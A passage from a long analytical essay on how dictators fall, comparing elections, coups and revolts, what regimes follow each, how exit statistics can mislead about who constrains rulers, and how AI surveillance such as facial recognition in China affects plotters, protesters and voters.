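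The votes still mattered in these cases. Nothing suggests that Gambia's army was about to abandon Jammeh before the election, or that Pinochet's colleagues would have ended his rule in 1990 if he had won. A published defeat can change what commanders expect one another to do, much as the radio announcement did in the earlier example of ten army units. Officers also learn who will soon control their pay and promotions, and those who switch sides can say they are following the constitution.

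Hungary is the best evidence that elections can check a ruler on their own, because no mutiny, palace plot or crowd forced Orbán out. But his quick concession doesn't show what he expected the police and the army to do if he tried to stay. He may have accepted the rules, decided that defiance would do him more harm than good, or doubted that anyone would obey him. In an established democracy, officials and soldiers expect one another to obey the winner, so a losing leader has little to gain by asking them for help. Voters can remove leaders most reliably where that expectation is strong, but leaders in those places are also the least like dictators. The lower defeat rate that Hern and Jacob find in autocracies is consistent with this, although their data cover who lost elections and not whether the losers left office.

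Electoral pressure can also work through the ruler's own party. The African National Congress forced Jacob Zuma to resign as South Africa's president in 2018, which Corrales and Stokes treat as an indirect effect of elections. South Africa was a democracy, but the same pressure can divide a ruling party in a more authoritarian system. In Kenya in 2002, President Daniel arap Moi chose the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta as his party's presidential candidate over more senior figures. Several of those senior figures defected, and the opposition won. Svolik's insider removals do not include such defections, even though insiders helped bring about the defeat.

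Whether term limits hold depends on similar calculations. Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico respected his limit partly because an ally he had chosen was likely to succeed him. In Ecuador, leaders of Rafael Correa's party encouraged him to step aside in 2017 because they feared losing with him, and his successor then reversed course. Hugo Chávez lost a 2007 referendum on abolishing Venezuela's presidential term limit, but won another in 2009 after offering to abolish limits for other elected posts too. Evo Morales of Bolivia lost a referendum on the same question in 2016 but ran again in 2019. After a disputed count and weeks of protest, police units mutinied, the head of the armed forces urged him to resign, and he left the country.

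## What follows each kind of exit

Between 1946 and 2012, democracy followed about 20% of autocrats' ousters, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz. The rate was 45% when a revolt removed the ruler and 10% when a coup did. Insiders who remove a dictator usually replace him with another.

Coups have still been followed by at least as many democracies as revolts have, because coups have been much more common. If these rates held for the 205 insider removals and 32 uprisings in Svolik's count, about 20 of the removals and 14 of the uprisings would have been followed by democracy. This estimate is rough because Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count only military coups and cover four more years than Svolik does.

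### Counting leaders and counting regimes

Geddes and colleagues looked instead at how regimes ended. Fewer than one in five regimes that were forced out gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through an election or a change in the rules.

The two studies count different events. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz study how the way a leader falls affects his country, so they count a coup that replaces one general with a colleague as an ouster without democracy. Geddes and colleagues study why regimes collapse, so they leave that coup out, which raises the share of the remaining coups that are followed by democracy. If half of all coups end the regime, as in the list of 78 coups in *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, then 10% of all coups is 20% of those that end a regime.

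Revolts can lead to democracy 45% of the time even though coerced breakdowns as a whole do so much less often, because revolts are a small part of that group. For example, if 15 of 100 coerced breakdowns were revolts, and seven of those revolts and ten of the other 85 breakdowns led to democracy, the overall rate would be only 17%.

The high rate of democratization after uncoerced breakdowns partly follows from the definitions. Geddes and colleagues record a regime as ending by election when an opponent wins a competitive vote and takes office, which is also close to their test for a democracy. Negotiated and electoral exits usually bring democracy, but the rate does not show that an overthrown ruler could have left that way.

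The chance of democracy also depends on the type of regime that falls. From 1946 to 2010, only military regimes were more likely to give way to democracy than to another autocracy. After the Cold War, democracy followed about two-thirds of dominant-party breakdowns and half of personalist ones. After the Arab uprisings, Geddes and colleagues used these averages to tentatively forecast a 67% chance of democracy in Tunisia and Egypt and a 50% chance in Libya and Yemen. They warned that violence would lower the odds.

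Tunisia became a democracy, but its president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament in 2021. Egypt elected a president, whom the army removed after a year. Libya and Yemen fell into civil war. A country can count as having democratised even if its democracy soon fails.

### The dispute over "good coups"

In February 2010 soldiers in Niger arrested President Mamadou Tandja, who had dissolved parliament and extended his term. They held elections the next year, and an opposition leader won. Some scholars call this a "good coup", one that overthrows a dictatorship and opens the way to democracy.

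Thyne and Powell (2016), in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy*, argue that coups generally promote democracy in authoritarian regimes. Officers who have just seized power need legitimacy and economic growth, and democratising quickly can help with both. A failed coup may also promote democracy, because the ruler sees that he must reform to survive. Using data on authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2008, they found that countries were more likely to democratise in the year of a coup and the two years after it. They counted a country as democratised once it scored at least 6 on Polity, a scale from −10 to 10.

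*Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans 2014) makes the narrower claim that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 installed durable rule, but most coups since then have led to competitive elections. Two-thirds of the countries that had a coup after 1991 held such elections within five years, according to The Monkey Cage's *Coups and democracy* (2012). In *A coup for democracy*, Goemans attributes the change partly to the loss of Soviet aid, which had given poor countries an alternative to Western donors. The countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold elections after their coups.

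Sceptics reply that most coups against dictators still produce another dictatorship. The figures below cover successful coups against dictatorships and use Geddes and colleagues' definition of a regime.

| What followed the coup | 1950–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The same regime under a new leader | 32% | 10% |
| A new dictatorship | 56% | 50% |
| Democracy within two years | 14% | 40% |

Democracy became almost three times as likely after a coup, but a new dictatorship remained the most common result. The 40% figure is lower than Marinov and Goemans's two-thirds partly because it covers two years rather than five and counts only transfers of power through free and fair elections. It also excludes coups against democracies, which often return to elections quickly, because those elections restore a democracy that the coup interrupted.

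The coups may not have caused the democratisation that followed. Military regimes have more coups than other dictatorships and are also more likely to democratise, so coups and democratisation could be correlated even if coups have no effect. The sceptics therefore compared years soon after a coup with other years under the same regime. After the Cold War, a recent coup raised the yearly chance of a new dictatorship by 27 percentage points. The estimated effect on democracy was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

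The political scientist Michael Miller objects that this comparison leaves out the most relevant cases. Niger's junta governed for only about a year, all of it soon after a coup, so there is no later period under the same regime to compare it with. The same is true of sixteen short-lived regimes after 1989, eight of which gave way to democracy. When years are compared within the same country rather than within the same regime, coups after the Cold War are associated with democratisation.

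Miller is right that a test of good coups should include Niger. But four of the eight democratising regimes had come to power by overthrowing a democracy, as in Thailand in 2006. That leaves four cases that support the argument: Niger, Haiti, Guinea-Bissau and Egypt after Mubarak. Four cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and in one of them, Egypt, elected government lasted only a year.

The claim about failed coups is weaker still. Only 6% of them were followed by democracy, and 3% by a new dictatorship.

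Coups can also affect how harshly a government treats its citizens. On a yearly measure of human rights, repression rose after coups that created new dictatorships and, since the Cold War, fell after those that led to democracy. In Guinea in 2008, Captain Dadis Camara seized power the day after the long-serving dictator Lansana Conté died, and some citizens welcomed him. Nine months later, security forces killed more than 150 people at a protest. Counts of civilian deaths before and after 49 coup attempts since 1990 are less conclusive. Most show no change, and deaths fell after only one attempt.

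### The coups since 2020

The recent African coups, none of which had restored civilian rule by March 2026, fit the sceptics' view better. Excluding the two from late 2025, which were too recent to judge, the coups took place in seven countries. If each country had a 40% chance of becoming democratic within two years, the chance that none would do so is only about 3%. The seven are not independent, since officers in neighbouring countries watch one another. But several of these coups overthrew elected presidents, and a quick return to democracy used to be more likely after such coups.

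Marinov and Goemans's explanation can account for this change, because plotters with other backers need not hold elections to please Western donors. After Egypt's 2013 coup, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states offered the new government $12 billion in aid (Oxford University Press blog, 2016). The juntas in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have turned to Russia. In 2025 Mali's rulers dissolved the political parties and gave General Assimi Goïta a renewable five-year term without an election. If foreign pressure produced the good coups of the 1990s and 2000s, they may have been limited to a period when Western governments had few rivals as donors.

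Economic ties may also affect whether a coup leads to democracy. Powell and Chacha (2016), in *Economic interdependence and post-coup democratization*, studied more than 200 coups between 1950 and 2010 and found that dependence on trade predicted democratisation better than the factors scholars usually cite. A junta that needs foreign buyers and investors has more to lose from isolation.

### After a coup during an uprising

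Koehler and Albrecht argue that endgame coups, in which the military removes a ruler during a mass uprising, are unlikely to bring democracy, even though much of the public is already demanding change. In their account, the generals usually act to save the regime and then face a crowd that feels cheated. In Sudan, for example, the generals who removed Bashir in 2019 agreed to share power with civilians, took it back in October 2021, and have been fighting one another since April 2023.

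Koehler and Albrecht examined what followed the irregular exits they had counted in Archigos. Serious unrest followed 24% of endgame coups and 12% of other coups. After allowing for income, regime type and earlier unrest, they estimated that the risk was six times higher after endgame coups. That estimate rests on very few cases, since the 24% is four of 17 endgame coups. If the two kinds of coup carried the same risk, four or more cases would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

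They also added endgames to Thyne and Powell's model of democratisation. Their estimate for endgame coups is strongly negative, and they conclude that such coups promote autocracy. But the full effect of an endgame coup combines that estimate with the large positive one for the uprising and the smaller positive one for any successful coup.

| In the past three years | Odds of democratisation, compared with neither event |
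|---|---|
| A coup without a mass uprising | 2.0 times |
| A mass uprising without a coup | 8.6 times |
| A coup during a mass uprising | 2.1 times |

If a country with no uprising or coup had a 2% chance of becoming democratic in a given year, an uprising without a coup would raise that chance to about 15%, and a coup during an uprising would raise it to about 4%. On these figures, an endgame coup is about as likely as any other coup to lead to democracy, but it removes most of the uprising's advantage. This conclusion is more modest than Koehler and Albrecht's and fits the individual cases better. Venezuela in 1958 and Mali in 1991 are on their list of endgame coups, and both countries soon held competitive elections.

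### Whether the kind of exit makes the difference

Countries where revolts succeed differ from those where coups do, so the 45% and 10% rates do not show what would have happened if the same ruler had fallen another way. A revolt large enough to remove a dictator is easier to organise in countries with big cities, trade unions, churches and student groups, which also help a democracy work. Coups are most common in poor countries with politically active armies, where an elected government would be fragile however it came to power.

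Timing also matters, because revolts became more common after the Cold War, when democracy was more likely after exits of many kinds. Suppose 14% of both revolts and coups led to democracy before 1990, and 40% of both did afterward. If four-fifths of the coups but a third of the revolts took place before 1990, democracy would follow 19% of coups and 31% of revolts. Timing alone would produce a gap of 12 percentage points, about a third of the real one.

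The way coders classify endgame coups probably widens the gap further. When generals take over during an uprising and keep power, a coder may record a coup rather than a revolt. The exits still counted as revolts are then disproportionately those in which the army let civilians govern.

Geddes and colleagues give a similar warning about their own figures, because they did not control for features of the society or the regime that might explain both why a ruler had to be forced out and why democracy did not follow. Personalist rulers, for instance, rarely negotiate and often leave behind no party or professional army that could manage a transition. Force may be the only realistic route from personalist rule to democracy, since about two-thirds of those transitions involved it.

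### What happens to the ruler

A dictator deciding whether to leave office has to consider what his successors will do to him. Using Archigos data, Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist dictators suffered exile, imprisonment or death immediately after losing office, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. Military rulers and monarchs fell in between. In every type except military regimes, rulers fared worse when the regime fell with them. After a regime falls, a ruler's enemies usually decide his fate instead of his former allies.

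Rulers whose regimes gave way to democracy fared much better than those whose regimes gave way to another autocracy. The last column below, calculated from these rates, shows when a ruler who cares only about avoiding punishment would fight rather than negotiate. It assumes that negotiating leads to democracy and that fighting and losing leads to a new autocracy.

| Type of regime | Punished after a new autocracy | Punished after democracy | Fights if his chance of winning is above |
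|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-party | 64% | 20% | 69% |
| Military | 63% | 37% | 41% |
| Personalist | 84% | 64% | 24% |

A party leader who negotiates has a 20% risk of punishment. If he fights with an even chance of winning, his risk is half of 64%, or 32%, so he does better to negotiate. A personalist ruler with the same chance of winning has a 64% risk if he negotiates and a 42% risk if he fights, so he fights. The risk of punishment can therefore make a personalist ruler harder to remove and increase the chance of a violent exit, which seldom leads to democracy. Fear of punishment may also make a dictator more willing to start a war in the hope of rallying support.

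These calculations probably exaggerate what a ruler gains by negotiating. Rulers who had killed fewer people may have been more willing to negotiate, and their successors may have had less reason to punish them. The category of punishment is also so broad that it includes both Ben Ali's exile in Saudi Arabia and Ceaușescu's execution, although a ruler facing execution would prefer exile.

Geddes and colleagues suggest that outsiders who want a personalist dictator to leave would probably have to offer him safe exile, whereas cutting aid might be enough to get a military or dominant-party regime to give up power. But an offer of exile is hard to make believable. Charles Taylor resigned as Liberia's president in 2003 and went to Nigeria, which had promised him refuge. Three years later Nigeria handed him over under international pressure, and a UN-backed court eventually sentenced him to 50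 years in prison for crimes in Sierra Leone's civil war. His victims had a strong claim to justice, but his case gave other dictators a reason to distrust promises of exile.

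## What exit counts do and do not show about the check on dictators

In records of how dictators fall, insiders carry out most forced removals. If the group that removes rulers most often also constrains them most, then the real check on a dictator is the elite around him.

The data support the statement about removals if it is limited to nonconstitutional exits, about two-thirds of which are attributed to insiders, but it is easily overstated. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, credits Svolik with showing that over two-thirds of authoritarian regimes end through coups. Svolik counted leaders, not regimes, and many coups remove the leader but leave the regime in place.

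Svolik concludes that the main political conflict in dictatorships appears to be among insiders rather than between the elite and the masses, but this claim is about who rulers lose power to.

Exit counts show which groups remove rulers, but it is doubtful that they also show which groups constrain them. A group constrains a ruler when he gives up something he wants because of what the group might do to him. This can only happen while he is in office, and exit data record the moment he leaves.

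### Threats that nobody has to carry out

People seldom have to carry out a threat that works. In an invented example, 100 rulers all fear a revolt. Ninety-five prevent one by making concessions, such as cheaper bread or the release of prisoners, and five fall to a revolt anyway. Forty of the 95 later fall to plots they could not foresee.

An exit dataset would list 45 of these rulers, 40 removed by insiders and 5 by crowds. That ratio of eight to one is higher than the six to one in Svolik's count. Yet fear of revolt changed how 95 rulers behaved, while the plots had no effect on anyone's behavior because nobody foresaw them.

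The same totals could also arise in the opposite case, where only insiders constrain rulers. Suppose the 100 rulers ignore the public, which can rarely organise, and spend everything they can on keeping their generals happy. Coups still remove 40 of them, and unexpected revolts remove five.

Dorsch and Maarek's model, in which elites stage coups to head off revolts, is an extreme case of the first story. In its basic version, the elite always replaces the ruler in time to prevent a revolution. Every exit would therefore be counted as the work of insiders, although many of the coups would not have happened without the danger of revolt.

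Exit counts can also understate how much insiders restrain dictators. China's Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao did not fall to coups, so neither is among the 205 insider removals, even though Svolik thinks their colleagues restrained them unusually well.

The bias could therefore run either way, depending on which threat rulers are better at preventing. A revolt needs thousands of people and has causes that everyone can see, such as rising food prices, while a plot needs only a few people and depends on secrecy. This suggests that rulers prevent a larger share of revolts than of plots. On the other hand, a ruler knows which few dozen officers could overthrow him and can have them all followed.

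If half of all serious plots succeed, the 205 removals in Svolik's count imply about 410 plots. If serious threats of revolt were just as common, the 32 successful uprisings would be about 8% of them. Nobody knows whether the success rates differed that much, because nobody has a list of the plots and revolts that rulers stopped before they began.

### Rulers who stay, rare threats and borrowed ones

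Exit data leave out rulers who are still in power. Kim Jong-un has ruled North Korea since 2011, and in 2013 he dismissed his powerful uncle, Chang Song-thaek, in front of a party meeting. His case is good evidence of how little some insiders can do to check a dictator, but a count of exits omits it. Other rulers may have lasted because they gave their colleagues or the public what they wanted, and exit data cannot distinguish them from Kim.

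Exit counts leave out rulers who stayed in power. Researchers can partly solve this problem by following every ruler through each year in office, as Sudduth and Bell did, which also lets them estimate the yearly risk of each kind of removal. But the data still don't show the threats that rulers prevented. A ruler who faces no danger and one who buys off a revolt every year are both recorded as staying in office.

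How often a threat removes rulers also doesn't show how dangerous it is once it arises. About half of the coup attempts that Powell and Thyne recorded between 1950 and 2010 succeeded. In the survey of 40 uprisings that the police could not contain, 31 rulers lost office within a year. This comparison overstates the danger from crowds, because the survey left out protests that the police had already defeated. But a ruler may reasonably treat a huge uprising as a greater emergency than a coup attempt, even though he will probably never face one.

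A dictator may also have more to lose from a revolution than from a coup. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year he has a 4% chance of falling to a coup by colleagues who would let him retire, a loss of 5, and a 1% chance of falling to a revolution, a loss of 30. His expected yearly loss is 0.2 from the coup and 0.3 from the revolution, so he should worry more about the revolution even though a coup is four times as likely to remove him.

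Finally, insiders may act because they foresee an uprising. Dorsch and Maarek's figures suggest that this matters a good deal in sub-Saharan Africa. They studied 38 countries from 1991 to 2007 and counted 46 coups and coup attempts. On average, a country had about a 7% chance of one each year. That chance was 4.4 percentage points higher when the intensity of riots was one standard deviation higher, and the association was stronger for riots near the capital.

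To separate cause from coincidence, they used droughts to predict riots, while allowing for economic growth. This raised the estimated increase to 12 points. That figure assumes that a drought affects coups only through riots and growth, which is doubtful because a drought can also leave a government short of money to pay its soldiers, or turn officers against a president who mishandles famine relief. The smaller estimate is safer as a description, though it can't show that riots caused the coups.

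### How rulers respond to the danger of revolt

Studies of what rulers do while in office come closer than exit counts to measuring how constrained rulers are. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, estimated each country's yearly risk of a revolution and of a coup from its institutions, economy and recent protests, and from the leader's age, health and time in office. They then tested whether these risks predicted changes in the winning coalition, the group whose support the ruler needs.

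The scale for the size of this coalition runs from 0 to 1. A country scores higher if its election authority and opposition parties are independent, if parties face few barriers, and if no family, army or single party controls the succession. In the main model, which covers 162 countries, a rise of ten percentage points in the risk of revolution was associated with an increase of about 0.014 in coalition size over roughly three years. The same rise in the risk of a coup was associated with a decrease of about 0.039. Rulers seem to have opened up the regime slightly when they feared the public and closed it when they feared insiders.

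Actual revolutions had no clear average effect. Rulers who survived a high risk of removal had usually changed their institutions more than others. Among rulers who fell, the level of risk made little difference to how much they had changed them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest that the rulers who fall are those who ignored the danger.

The study supports, but does not prove, the claim that rulers respond to threats that never materialise. Its risk estimates predict coups and revolutions poorly. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected this, because a ruler who can see a threat will try to stop it. But the predictions would also be poor if the estimates were simply bad. The sample also includes democracies, so its results are not only about dictators. And the conditions that raise the estimated risk could change institutions even if rulers were not responding to the threat. A recession, for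 example, may make a government dependent on foreign lenders who want it to hold elections.

Other research on concessions reaches similar conclusions. Dorsch and Maarek cite studies by Toke Aidt and his co-authors that link popular unrest to democratic concessions in sub-Saharan Africa and in Britain before the Great Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote. Britain was not a modern dictatorship, but its rulers had to weigh giving more people the vote against risking a revolution.

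Rulers who fear a revolt can also use force to prevent it. Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, distinguish repression that responds to a protest from repression meant to prevent one, such as curfews, surveillance and the arrest of organisers. They cite evidence that governments repress in advance when the population includes many young people or when a neighbouring country has a civil war. If this preventive repression works, the data contain arrests but not the protest that the arrests prevented.

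Ritter and Conrad tested this with daily records of protest and repression in African provinces from 1990 to 2012 and American states from 1974 to 1995. Because a government's expected response affects who dares to protest, they used rainfall, which keeps people at home, to isolate changes in protest unrelated to the government. More protest led to more repression only where governments were unlikely to have repressed in advance. Where governments probably had repressed in advance, the people who still protested were unusually determined, and the government's response followed no clear pattern.

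This finding undermines part of the first invented example, which assumed that frightened rulers make concessions. If 70 of the 95 rulers had prevented revolt with arrests and only 25 with cheaper bread, fear of revolt would have influenced all 95 but led only 25 to treat the public better.

The real proportions of rulers who open up and rulers who tighten restrictions are unknown. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz expected rulers to respond to the growing risk of revolt mainly by tightening restrictions on political and civil liberties, as Russia did with its "foreign agents" law, which targets organisations with foreign funding. The small average opening that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found may therefore combine large openings by some rulers with large restrictions by others.

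### How rulers respond to the danger of a coup

Purges are a poor measure of how much a ruler fears insiders. In Sudduth's model of purges, officers compare their chance of overthrowing the ruler now with their chance after he dismisses some of them. Suppose their chance is 20% today, because a recent coup has left them unsure of one another, and would normally rise to 40% next year. The ruler can dismiss enough of them to keep next year's chance at 20%, and they will accept it because striking now would be no better. If their chance today is 40%, any dismissal would leave them with a lower chance next year, which gives them a reason to strike at once.

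When insiders pose a strong threat, the data therefore show fewer purges. Sudduth tested the argument on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, and reported strong evidence that dictators purge when the risk of a coup is low. She recorded purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. In some of the other 2,880, the ruler must have wanted to dismiss a general but been afraid to.

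Milton Obote of Uganda misjudged this danger. He tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, but Amin still had the support of most of the army and overthrew him in 1971. Pakistan's Nawaz Sharif, an elected prime minister, made the same mistake in 1999. He dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country, and officers loyal to Musharraf arrested Sharif within 17 hours.

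Sudduth's study is better evidence on purges than Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's because she recorded purges directly. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say rulers respond to a high risk of a coup by purging their supporters, which seems to contradict her. But they infer purges from an index that measures changes such as new barriers to opposition parties and does not count dismissals. Their three-year span could also include both a dangerous year, in which the ruler leaves his generals alone, and a safer one, in which he dismisses them. In both studies, insiders influence what the ruler does.

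Even a recorded dismissal may have little to do with fear. Dictators move and dismiss members of the elite for a mixture of reasons, some of them mundane, according to *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026). A purge can also be partly a message to the public. *Military purges and the recurrence of civil conflict* (Braithwaite and Sudduth, 2016) argues that removing a powerful officer may deter unrest by showing opponents that the regime can identify and remove dangerous people.

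### What rulers sacrifice to guard against their own side

The best argument for inferring from exits that insiders constrain dictators is that rulers make large sacrifices to protect themselves from insiders. They purge officers, create rival armed forces and manipulate the army's finances, and Powell adds that they may start disputes with other countries. An army facing a foreign enemy is busy, and much of it is far from the palace.

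Some of these precautions make the army worse at fighting. Braithwaite and Sudduth note that researchers often argue this about coup-proofing in general, and that a weaker army could encourage rebellion. A ruler who accepts a weaker army presumably thinks his own officers are more likely to overthrow him than rebels or a foreign army are.

Saddam Hussein's conduct during Iraq's war with Iran fits this reasoning. In the early years he promoted officers for loyalty and tightly controlled their decisions from Baghdad. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he gave his generals more freedom and let them train their best units for large attacks, and in 1988 the army retook Faw. Chemical weapons and Iran's exhaustion also helped. But he had held his army back for years of war, and he loosened his control only when losing to Iran became the more urgent danger.

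Guarding against a coup can leave a ruler more exposed to mass protest, so the threat he chooses to guard against shows which he fears more. Of the 40 rulers in the survey of uprisings, 28 had set up a rival force to watch the army, although armies with such a rival were, if anything, less willing to repress protesters. If those rulers had feared the public most, they would have had good reason to keep the army united and content. However, a rival force, such as a militarised police, can also be useful against crowds.

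The way a ruler organises his security forces is better evidence of his fears than the total amount he spends on them. The same secret police can watch both generals and students, and a large budget may be meant to pay officers rather than to control anyone. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski 2024) shows in a formal model that higher security spending can even go with a lower capacity for repression when the security services are corrupt.

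These sacrifices are good evidence that many dictators fear their own side. Unlike the first invented example, in which nobody could foresee a plot, real rulers expect plots and arrange their armies accordingly. But the same evidence raises doubts about whether this fear restrains them in any way that helps the people they rule.

### Who rules and how he rules

Insiders are clearly a check on whether a particular dictator stays in office. But they may not limit how much he can tax, jail or kill ordinary people, because their fears and interests do not have to match the public's.

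| What the ruler fears | How he may respond | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Wider rights or more public spending | Much of the population |
| Revolt | Bans, surveillance and arrests | The ruler and his allies |
| Coup | Better pay, posts and consultation for officers | Insiders |
| Coup | Purges, rival forces or a foreign dispute | The ruler and the people he promotes |

Much of what insiders win from a ruler is protection for themselves. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, find that dictators carefully target the violence they use against their own supporters to avoid a backlash. Rulers are often far less careful with violence against the public.

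Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe shows how far the interests of insiders and the public can diverge. He wrecked the economy but kept the loyalty of the army and the ruling elite for 37 years. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute his fall to his failing health and to insiders' fear that his wife would succeed him.

Insiders can also push a ruler towards harsher policies. Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy Part II* describes research by Davenport and co-authors on 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006. The research found that autocrats harshly repressed protest to keep the support of military leaders, but that repression far beyond what the protests seemed to require made removal by revolution more likely. On this evidence, the risk of revolution limited repression more than military leaders did.

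Insiders sometimes restrain a ruler in ways that help everyone. After Stalin's death in 1953, his successors stopped the mass terror, which had threatened them too, and released more than a million prisoners within months. Members of a ruling coalition may also prefer a more open regime if they expect to be purged next. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that this is most likely in regimes that are neither very closed nor very open, where insiders' privileges are already diluted and they could gain if the regime became either more open or more closed.

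In Dorsch and Maarek's model, insiders are more likely to remove a ruler who damages the economy than one who manages it well, which on average makes citizens better off. But the insiders do this only because citizens might otherwise revolt. If a revolt were impossible, they would remove a ruler only when he failed to bring them enough money.

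## How AI surveillance affects plotters, protesters and voters

A dictator can guard only against threats he knows about. The Soviet Union and East Germany needed huge numbers of informers and clerks to find disloyal people, because someone had to listen to each tapped call and read each report. AI systems can transcribe calls, match faces in a crowd to identity photographs and search millions of messages for signs of dissent, so a ruler can watch far more people with fewer staff. How much this protects him depends on whether he is watching plotters, protesters or voters.

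### What each group has to reveal

Plotters have to talk before they can be sure of one another. Suppose an ally needs to sound out eight officers, and each conversation has a 2% chance of reaching the ruler. He has an 85% chance of going undetected. If the coup then has a 90% chance of success, his overall chance is 77%, just above the 73% the ally in the earlier example needed to rebel. If monitoring of phones and movements raises the risk to 10% per conversation, his overall chance falls to 39%, and he stays loyal.

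Surveillance is less useful against a coup during a mass uprising, because the generals are already meeting every day. The ruler's best protection against that kind of coup is to stop crowds from forming.

Protesters have to gather, but a large crowd lowers each person's risk of arrest. If police can arrest only 500 people from a crowd of 100,000, each person's risk is 0.5%. Facial recognition weakens this protection because police can identify people from recordings and visit them over the following weeks. Surveillance exposes organisers even earlier, when they announce a date or travel to the capital. But it does not always prevent protest. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, even as police traced and questioned participants.

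Voters need to know what the ruler has done, and they have to believe that their votes will count. Automated filters can delete reports of corruption or shootings before many people see them, and AI-generated posts can bury the rest. A ruler can also frighten voters if he knows how they vote. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million people who had signed petitions to remove him from office, and distributed their names to officials through a program called Maisanta. The signers' earnings later fell by 5%. With AI, a ruler might infer a similar list from people's messages and contacts, even if they had signed nothing.

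AI is less useful to a ruler for falsifying the vote count. Venezuela's opposition could still publish tally sheets in 2024, and Maduro stayed because the army backed him. Fake videos do not guarantee victory. In October 2025 a senior aide to Viktor Orbán shared an AI-generated video in which Péter Magyar appeared to announce pension cuts, but Magyar won the election six months later.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

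Some of the most detailed evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' contracts for facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

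It is harder to establish whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the places with the most unrest buy the most. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather. When unrest breaks out somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and visibility help predict whether it will also break out in a given prefecture. They could then compare how much unrest occurred in prefectures with more and less facial recognition when the weather favored it.

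A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police facial recognition cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in the combined stock of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras without the software did not clearly reduce unrest. Neither did facial recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects richer or better-run local governments.

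The estimate for facial recognition alone is of borderline statistical significance in some versions of the analysis. The technology was not randomly assigned, so security agencies that bought more of it may have differed in ways the study could not measure. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and few could have threatened the national leadership. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

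The technology is also spreading to other countries. Beraja and colleagues found that firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. A ruler whose country has no AI industry can therefore buy much of what he needs.

### Arrests in place of public services

Surveillance can also change how a ruler treats people who have not protested. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that dictators usually can't tell the few radicals who might organise a protest from the many moderates who would only join one. Such a ruler can use welfare and public services to discourage the moderates from joining, but these are expensive because everyone receives them.

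Suppose a county has 1,000 discontented residents, 20 of them radicals. If the police arrest 20 of the 1,000 at random, they will catch fewer than one radical on average. If surveillance identifies all 20 radicals, the same number of arrests could leave the moderates without organisers, and the ruler can spend less on keeping the moderates content.

Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China introduced in stages. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005. The system linked population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the local police received an alert and could send officers to stop the journey.

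After 2005, public security spending rose 11.6% more in those prefectures than in the roughly 280 others. Two other ways of accounting for the possibility that repressive places installed the system sooner gave increases of 3.6% and 6.9%. Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly where the system was complete. The shortfall in spending on public services was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so the extra security spending can explain only part of it.

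The next phase added street cameras in about 660 counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. On average, each of these places had about 0.1 more recorded political prisoners a year than it would have had without the cameras. That nearly doubled the usual rate, but it amounts to only about 60 more recorded prisoners a year across all 660, though the records surely miss many arrests. By 2017 the difference between places with and without the cameras had disappeared, perhaps because police had already jailed most of the activists they could find, or activists had learned to hide.

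Xu's study shows that local governments became more repressive, but not that their rulers became safer. It covers mostly older technology, since its data end in 2017 and much of the Golden Shield consisted of databases, keyword searches and ordinary cameras. Xu's data and those of Beraja and colleagues both predate the language models that can summarise a long conversation or draft thousands of different posts.

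In a talk summarised in Rutgers University's *China Calendar* (2022), Xu compared digital surveillance with surveillance by people. Both deterred political participation, but Xu argued that digital surveillance could expand quickly because citizens find it less intrusive and resist it less.

This tolerance may have limits. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents in China. They asked about four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public places, and told some respondents that the state used surveillance for political control. They argue that people weigh the risks and benefits of each measure instead of accepting or rejecting surveillance as a whole.

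Surveillance may lose its effect on behaviour over time, even among people who accept it. Using evidence from China, Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that being watched makes people comply with everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to the cameras and reconsider the risk of breaking a rule. If political behaviour follows the same pattern, a ruler would have to keep punishing people to maintain the deterrent.

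### When both sides have better technology

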